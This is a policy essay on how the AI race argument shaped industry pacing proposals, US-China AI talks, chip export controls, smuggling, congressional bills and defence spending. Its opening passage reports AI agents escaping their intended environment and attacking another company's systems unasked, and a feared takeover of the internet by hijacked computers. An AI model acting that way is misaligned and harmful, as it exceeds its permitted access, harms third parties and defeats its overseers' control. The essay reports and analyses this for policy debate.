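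The subject became more urgent in August, when OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its frontier work in response. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model hailed as a generational leap towards AGI.

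On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. His plan had three parts:

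1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which it could do alone. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. He said he had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the problems of stronger ones.

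*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang had dissented two days before the essay appeared. Neither Washington nor Beijing took up the proposal that weekend.

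### The antitrust dispute

An agreement among AI companies to limit AI progress might be illegal in America. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce is one of the clearest violations. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger public safety.

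Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver to let competitors hold safety talks. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The two positions are compatible, since a company can test its own models or admit evaluators without anyone's permission, while a common speed limit needs an agreement. An American waiver would also not cover Europe, where, as Constantin explains, regulators stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

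On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI. The plaintiffs argue that such an agreement would harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based their case on public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's refusal to wait for one.

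These statements are ambiguous evidence of a conspiracy. Amodei's request for permission to coordinate suggests that he did not think he could already do so legally, and a company is allowed to copy a rival's policy if it decides alone. But competitors can also reach an understanding through public announcements, and Altman matched Amodei's commitment almost immediately. The content of the commitment also matters, because limiting the rate of progress would delay products, while admitting evaluators need not.

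Other critics doubted Amodei's motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public, while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that froze every company in place would benefit the one in front. This is a good reason for a government to set the limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is unnecessary.

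President Trump responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he met executives including Musk, Brockman, Amodei and Huang, and also backed more data centres (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Six companies signed the resulting White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord resembles the part of Amodei's plan that companies could carry out on their own, and lets them decide how fast to go.

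### The accusation that Anthropic is racing

In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, accused Anthropic of racing while warning against it. Amodei defended the company's approach that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He argued that Anthropic makes the industry safer by adopting good practices that rivals then have to copy. For example, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic for one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He acknowledged that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

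That acknowledgement is close to the critics' accusation. Amodei and the critics disagree mainly about whether Anthropic's influence is worth the extra speed. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is some evidence for Amodei, because a rival is copying a safety practice. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than losing time. A rival copying a slowdown that Anthropic had begun alone would be stronger evidence.

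Amodei preferred to put the limits into law. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. He said Anthropic had begun working with evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily.

### American and Chinese talks

In May 2024, the American and Chinese governments met in Geneva for their first official talks devoted to AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was modest, but it concerned a danger that both countries could reduce without comparing their best models.

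Trump and Xi discussed AI in May 2026 and met again in Washington in September. On 25 September the White House announced a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. The leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

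An incident channel could be valuable if, for example, an American laboratory's agents accidentally attacked Chinese computers and Beijing might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. But a channel does not limit what either country builds. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's announcement. The two presidents planned to meet twice more before the end of the year. Amodei welcomed the channel in November but still asked America to hold firm on export controls.

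In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a permanent world body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China suggested basing in Shanghai. The accompanying action plan covered safety, technology sharing and help for developing countries, so the proposal is closer to open science than Altman's inspectorate is. It would also serve China's interests, since a body in Shanghai would give Beijing influence over standards, and wider sharing is attractive to a country that America denies chips.

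Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations in September 2025 that America rejected centralised international control of AI. Both the Chinese organisation and an agency like the one Altman had described would have to overcome that objection, but a direct deal between America and China might avoid it. Before the September summit, the investor Albert Wenger argued on his blog, Continuations, that even a coarse agreement would considerably delay self-improving AI, because such AI depends on adding huge amounts of computing capacity.

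### Where cooperation and competition collide

A company can cooperate on safety and compete on capability without contradicting itself if the information it shares makes everyone safer but doesn't help anyone build a stronger model. A warning about an accident meets this condition. If OpenAI told a Chinese laboratory how its own agents got out, both could guard against the same failure, and neither would gain much advantage.

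Research on controlling models is harder to separate from research on improving them. OpenAI developed training from human feedback partly for safety, and the same technique made ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of customers. In its 2023 plan for AGI, OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. A company that believes this has a safety reason to keep competing to build the most capable models, and sharing its safety methods may also help its competitors.

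With a speed limit, the two goals conflict directly, because the safety measure is a restriction on capability. Suppose that America halves its speed for a year and so makes six months' worth of ordinary progress. What happens to its lead depends on China:

| American lead at the start | Chinese speed | American lead after a year |
|---:|---|---:|
| 6 months | Full | None |
| 6 months | Three quarters | 3 months |
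| 6 months | Half | 6 months |
| 18 months | Full | 12 months |

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". If America slowed down, it would keep its whole lead only if China slowed down equally. But with a large enough lead, America could lose some of it and still be ahead. Amodei wants export controls to provide that lead, so he can consistently support both the controls and a slowdown.

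Supporting both the controls and an agreement with China is harder, though there is a precedent. America restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while the two countries negotiated limits on nuclear missiles. But by 1972 both had enormous arsenals, so each had something to trade. If China slowed down at the same rate as America, it would be agreeing to stay behind. It might accept because it also fears losing control of AI, but it would probably want something in return. The obvious thing to ask for is chips, which Amodei most wants to withhold.

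Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot stop while China continues, but sees a deeper contradiction in Amodei's position. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet his case for an American lead assumes that America would control the AI it built. Both claims can be true only if careful developers can keep control and careless ones cannot. The lead would then have to belong to a careful developer, not just an American one.

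Checking compliance would create its own conflict over access. Anthropic is giving its evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, but it won't even sell its models to Chinese-owned companies, so it would be very unlikely to give Chinese inspectors the same access. Counting chips from outside would reveal fewer secrets, which was part of the appeal of OpenAI's 2023 plan to track compute and energy.

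Such a count would not reveal everything, because better algorithms let a lab build a stronger model with the same compute. In 2023 the Biden administration told developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A pacing agreement that used the same threshold would miss an equally capable model that took less compute to train.

Inspectors would have to test the models to find out what a country's laboratories had built, so each government would have to give its rival's inspectors access to the systems it most wanted to protect.

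## How has the race argument shaped export controls?

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. Presidents Biden and Trump both defended their chip policies as ways to win a race, but they defined the race differently. Biden's officials mainly wanted to slow China's development of frontier AI, while Trump's have cared more about getting the rest of the world, and for a time China, to depend on American technology.

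### The 2021 commission and the first chip controls

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business, but none from a chip maker. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

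The commission wanted America to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It recommended working with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the machines that print the finest circuits out of China. It proposed lighter controls on the chips themselves, under which exporters would certify that their customers would not use them for human rights abuses and would report what they sold to China.

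In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, to send the most powerful AI chips to China. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories. BIS justified the rules mainly by military competition, arguing that the chips could improve Chinese weapons and speed up military decisions.

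BIS measured a chip's power by multiplying the number of operations it could do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. A chip needed a licence only if it reached BIS's limit of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Speed between chips matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and those chips constantly share their results.

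Nvidia responded by slowing the connection between chips. It sold China the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a similar version of its next chip. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s. These chips complied with the rule but were still good enough to train a model close to the frontier.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed, so a score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence. It also began to measure performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that a company could not avoid the limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. BIS called the score total processing performance, or TPP, and later rules use the same measure.

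The revision also required licenses for exports to more than 40 other countries from which chips might reach China, and to foreign branches of companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just below another of the new limits, a TPP of 2,400 for a chip of its density.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB per second) | Licence for China under 2022 rule? | Licence for China under 2023 rule? |
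|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

Companies disagreed about the controls from early on. In July 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, asked the government to hold off on further restrictions until it had studied the effects of the existing ones. That month Dario Amodei urged the Senate to secure the supply chain. BIS came closer to Amodei's position, though any fixed limit gives chip makers a reason to design products just below it.

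### The diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued a worldwide export rule. Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the rule limited exports by destination, volume and end user. Eighteen close allies could buy without restriction, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New AI Rule Aims to Prevent Misuse of US Technology*. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, remained shut out.

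The roughly 120 countries in between each faced a default cap of 790 million TPP through 2027. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s per country. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards the cap, and companies that met security standards could get permission to ship more.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and exempted open-weight models. This was the first time BIS had treated a trained model as a controlled export.

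Biden's officials made both versions of the race argument. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addressed the frontier by warning against moving this critical technology offshore. It also addressed diffusion, saying the goal should be that "the world's AI runs on American rails." Officials reasoned that countries wanted American chips so badly that Washington could demand security promises in return. That works as long as buyers have no other supplier, and countries that resent the terms have more reason to look for one.

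Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all said their preferred version of the rule would help America stay ahead. Nvidia objected that the rule would squander America's advantage, and Microsoft asked the government to remove the caps. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but let more countries into the top one. Anthropic supported the rule and asked BIS to tighten parts of it, for example by lowering the number of chips a buyer could get without a licence.

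The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS said it would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Both steps suit the diffusion race, since they made American chips easier for most countries to buy and Chinese ones riskier.

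BIS promised a replacement for the withdrawn rule but did not say what would be in it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes continuing confusion about which parts of the old rule still applied. BIS did not formally rescind the old rule until November 2026.

### How the H20 and H200 became exports again

In April 2025, a month before withdrawing the diffusion rule, the Trump administration tightened controls on China by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 there, or any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. The administration said it was concerned that a buyer might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or pass them on to someone who would. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result.

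The H20 was slow at calculation, with about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but its memory was faster. A chip that runs a language model has to read the model's weights from memory for each word it produces, so memory often limits its speed. The H20 was therefore poor for training a large model but quite good for running one. BIS's 2023 formula measured calculation but not memory speed, which is a decent technical argument for the April restriction.

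By July the government had agreed to let sales resume, after Jensen Huang personally lobbied the president. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick, calling the decision "a strategic misstep". In August the government said it would take 15 percent of the revenue from the sales.

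Lutnick bluntly made the diffusion argument for selling chips. Phenomenal World recounts that his wording angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20 and to use domestic chips or older hardware. Announcing a policy of making another country dependent probably makes it harder to carry out.

In December 2025 Trump then said Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds, which he called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). He may have chosen that word because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications for these sales case by case instead of usually refusing them.

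The new terms covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits allowed sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X but excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. Exporters had to show that American customers had enough supply, and could send China no more than half the volume they sold at home. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export. Trump's policy thus used a diffusion argument to justify the sales and frontier arguments to limit them.

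The 25 percent fee helps with neither race. If H200s would let China catch up at the frontier, the fee would not undo the damage. If the purpose is to take customers from Huawei, the fee makes that harder by raising the price or shrinking Nvidia's profit. The fee does raise money, and it may have made the policy easier to defend to voters.

Few of the chips seem to have reached China. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that BIS granted licences in May 2026, but Nvidia said they had generated little interest. It also reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, though it still made $2.4 billion in China from weaker chips in its latest quarter.

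*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a republished *Fortune* commentary, says that regulators cleared nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon lists as having links to the Chinese military. It also cites reporting that Commerce approved H200s for a company called New Matrix, whose registered address was empty. These approvals reflect poorly on case-by-case review, even if Nvidia never delivered most of the chips.

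### One chip sale under two races

Suppose a Chinese cloud company applies to buy 10,000 H200s at $30,000 each. Each chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of full speed, which is realistic for training, the 10,000 chips could train a model using 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little under ten months.

An official who cares only about the frontier race would ask what chips the buyer could get without the sale. If the buyer could get none, refusing the licence would prevent its training run. If American developers were waiting for the same 10,000 chips, the sale would be twice as bad, because America would lose as much compute as China gained.

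An official who cares only about the diffusion race would ask whether Nvidia was taking business from Huawei. Dwarkesh Patel's figures put Huawei's 910C at a third to half the performance of an H200, so a buyer would need 20,000 to 30,000 of them to match 10,000 H200s. If Huawei had that many to spare, Nvidia's sale would deprive it of a large order and keep the buyer's programmers on CUDA. But if Huawei could already sell every chip it made, it would sell those chips to someone else.

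| Without the sale | Frontier race | Diffusion race |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer gets no chips | Refuse, since the sale adds a training run | Approve, since America gains a user |
| The buyer gets enough Huawei chips | Nearly neutral, since China has the compute either way | Approve, since Huawei loses an order |
| American developers get the H200s, and the buyer gets nothing | Refuse, since the gap narrows twice over | Unclear, since Nvidia sells the same number of chips |

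The two officials disagree most when Huawei is short of chips, as the forecast Anthropic cites implies it will be in 2026 and 2027. If Huawei had plenty, they could agree to sell. A licensing decision therefore depends more on Huawei's output, which could change from year to year, than on almost anything in the officials' speeches.

Both officials would approve a sale to a Malaysian company serving Malaysian hospitals, provided no American developer was waiting for the chips. If the company then rented the chips to a Chinese AI developer, the first official would feel cheated, but the second might be happy because the Chinese developer would still be using American technology.

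### The AI exports programme

The diffusion rule was meant to spread American technology by limiting who could have it. In July 2025 President Trump instead ordered the Commerce Department to help American companies sell it abroad. Under the American AI exports programme, groups of companies propose complete packages, including chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The government chooses which packages to support, and can then help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

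The diffusion rule required a foreign country to accept American security conditions before it could buy large numbers of chips, whereas under the exports programme the government offers the country a package with security measures built in. Under both policies, Washington hopes the country will run its AI on American technology and keep the chips away from China. The packages still need export licences, so the government can still refuse them.

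The order also set out to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, which made the diffusion race official policy. Altman had described a similar goal to the Senate two months earlier, when he said he wanted the whole world to use American technology. At a Washington summit that September, AMD's Lisa Su accepted that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled" but stressed the opportunity to spread American AI.

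An article in Phenomenal World describes the programme as a simplified version of the diffusion rule and argues that it could trap poorer countries. China grew rich partly by learning from foreign technology, but a country that buys a package of AI services only rents access and doesn't gain the skills to build its own. The objection is strongest for closed models, because a country with an open-weight model and its own data centre would have more freedom, though it would still have to buy the next generation of chips from others.

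Much of the American case for exporting AI chips is that other countries will come to depend on them, but that dependence gives those countries a reason to hesitate. A government that saw Washington impose caps on chip exports in January 2025 and drop them in May might reasonably wonder how long its supply would last.

### Megaspeed and the smuggling estimates

Selling chips through other countries also creates chances for diversion. The Megaspeed case brought this to public attention. The company serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, and American officials suspect that it also sent Nvidia chips on to China.

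If Megaspeed moved controlled chips to China, it broke American law. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, so export controls did not cover renting to Chinese customers.

The Department of Justice (2026), jointly with the Commerce Department, published an unusual account of its open investigation into Megaspeed. Commerce began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

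*The China syndrome* estimates that Nvidia shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of chips through Megaspeed, while Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals. Neither figure shows how many chips reached China.

The affair became a political crisis in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after admitting a relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, and Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should return. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, accused the Commerce Department of acting too late on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If Trump was right,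 the government had prioritized a trade truce over the race it said it had to win.

Megaspeed is one company in a larger trade. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $20 billion. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that China gets another quarter of its AI compute through remote access. *The China syndrome* cites both estimates.

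If the two estimates are comparable and do not overlap, China got more than half of its AI compute by going around the controls. That is very uncertain, because smuggling isn't publicly recorded and researchers may count chips abroad differently. But even half the estimated amount would be a serious leak. It would also help explain, as Anthropic argues, how Chinese laboratories stayed close behind American ones. It would not show that the controls are useless, since smuggled chips cost more and come without the maker's support.

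Authorities have caught some of the smuggling. Between Trump's return to office and November, the Department of Justice charged 17 people in six investigations into alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November, days after Huang resigned, BIS issued a rule on renting chips. Work on the rule had begun before the resignation, and it took effect on 19 November. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested the rule could help the department answer its critics.

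The rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. That limit is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Linked data centres count as one, which prevents an operator from staying under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings.

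A cluster that size is tiny compared with those developers use for frontier training. If a Chinese company rented 760 H200s and ran them at 40 percent of full speed, it would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The limit therefore allows much ordinary business use and some research, but not large training runs. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, presumably because BIS sees them as commercial and not as a way to develop frontier AI.

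The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters can avoid the licence requirement by reporting their shipments, as Stan explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). That exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones, which helps the United States in the diffusion race but may well annoy the five governments.

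The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in the rule that the restrictions would make it harder for companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. This is a frontier argument. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau also promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

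Lawyers and critics have found weaknesses in the licence requirement. An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips, and Huang told the Senate that it is hard to know one's end users. A data centre that already serves large Chinese customers has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is weaker for a company that already has all the chips it needs than for one that wants to expand. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may challenge them.

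The deeper problem is that the rule controls the supply of chips but not their rental. *The China syndrome* compares it to a law that licenses the sale of a printing press but does not cover who rents time on it. BIS probably had little choice, since Congress had not clearly given it power over cloud services. The same rule formally removed the diffusion rule's controls on model weights, so BIS extended its control over compute while giving up a control on the models developers build with it.

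### The bills before Congress

Congress has tried several times to write its own version of the race argument into law. The Senate's version of the 2025 defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority. Congress dropped it from the final text that December, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Trump's H200 terms then included a weaker form of the same idea, requiring exporters to show that sales to China would not leave Americans short.

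Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that supporters moved in July 2026 to add three more measures on China and chips to the next defence bill, and that Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members often attach measures that might never get a vote on their own.

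| Bill | What it would do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority for advanced chips | Dropped in December 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS power over renting controlled chips through the cloud | Passed the House 369–22 in January; Senate version pending |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defence bill |
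| AI Overwatch Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months, address remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences | Agreed for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American controls on chipmaking machines within 150 days | Agreed for the defence bill |

The companies mostly opposed these bills. On 3 September trade groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. They argued that merely appearing to increase government control over American technology would make foreign customers distrust it. Roll Call reported that Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's lobbying. OpenAI's membership in the council is in tension with its warnings about China's progress, though a trade group's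 letter does not prove that every member agrees with all of it.

The distrust argument deserves some weight, because a foreign government might fear that a chip that reports its location could do other things. But buyers who object to tracking can switch away from American chips only if they have a good alternative, and companies that ask for looser controls tend to stress how much better American chips are. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tracking software. That would make it hard for Nvidia to argue that tracking must drive customers away.

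The MATCH Act follows the commission's 2021 advice to work with the Netherlands and Japan, but it would apply American controls to allies' chipmaking equipment if they did not restrict it themselves. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes the most advanced of these machines and expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from servicing them.

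Senate Democrats used Xi Jinping's visit in September to press for a vote. Chuck Schumer, their leader, said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". A White House spokesman replied that Trump had put in place the most rigorous export controls in modern history. Both used the race argument, and each can cite the H200 policy as support, because Trump loosened an old rule but still refused to sell China the best chips.

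Tim Scott, whose banking committee oversees export controls, first supported the chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed, and that he gave it shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Senators also voted to subpoena Lutnick if he did not attend a 17 December hearing about Nvidia chips in China. The defence bill still needed the approval of both chambers and Trump's signature. His White House had helped to remove the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

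## How has the race argument shaped investment and domestic regulation?

People have used the race argument to support export controls, which limit what China can buy. They have also used it to argue about what America spends on AI, what it builds, where its investors may put their money and how far it regulates AI companies. Congress has approved some of their requests but turned down several of the largest.

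### Public money for AI

Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI raised billions from Microsoft and other private investors instead.

Seven years later, in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made a similar proposal. It recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The original Manhattan Project was the secret government effort to build the atomic bomb. The commission's version would have given leading AI, cloud and data centre companies multiyear contracts, though it named no sum. One of the commission's members, Jacob Helberg,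 was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to the military.

Congress responded on a much smaller scale. In December 2025 it told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. President Trump had compared his Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to give scientists AI tools and the use of government supercomputers, not to build AGI.

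In 2021 Eric Schmidt's commission recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, and two years later Alexandr Wang also asked the House for more. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew steadily at first, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. A fivefold rise would have taken it to about $4 billion. In the same years Wang's company, Scale AI, won a $249 million defence deal, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

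Developers also changed their own rules to allow military work. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta offered its models for national security work that November. In February 2025 Google gave up its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in a global competition for AI. That summer the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

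The AI Now Institute had predicted that the Trump administration would expect something in return for treating AI as a national asset. Early in 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A company that tells the government its technology will decide a contest between nations should expect the government to want control over how that technology is used.

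In April 2026 the White House asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that develops drones and the software to coordinate them. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million the office had received the year before. According to Defense One (2026), the office had absorbed Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in 2023 to counter China by fielding large numbers of cheap drones. The Pentagon also wanted close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and the facilities to run them. DefenseScoop quotes an official who justified this request by citing the White House's AI Action Plan.

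Most of the drone money depended on a special bill. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains that only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the regular budget. The White House put the rest in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. In June two senior Republicans on the Senate's spending committee, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, indicated they did not expect such a bill to pass. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he might then sacrifice some traditional weapons to protect the drones, but would still have to buy fewer drones and move more slowly.

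In November the Senate Appropriations Committee offered an additional $3 billion for the drone group, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the committee's bill. That was less than 6 percent of what the White House wanted from the special package. In the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the senators named China first among four adversaries but wrote that progress needed steady annual funding and would not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". Munitions were a more immediate worry because military operations that year had exposed thin stocks, and the committee put $47.2 billion into them.

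### Help for companies that build data centres

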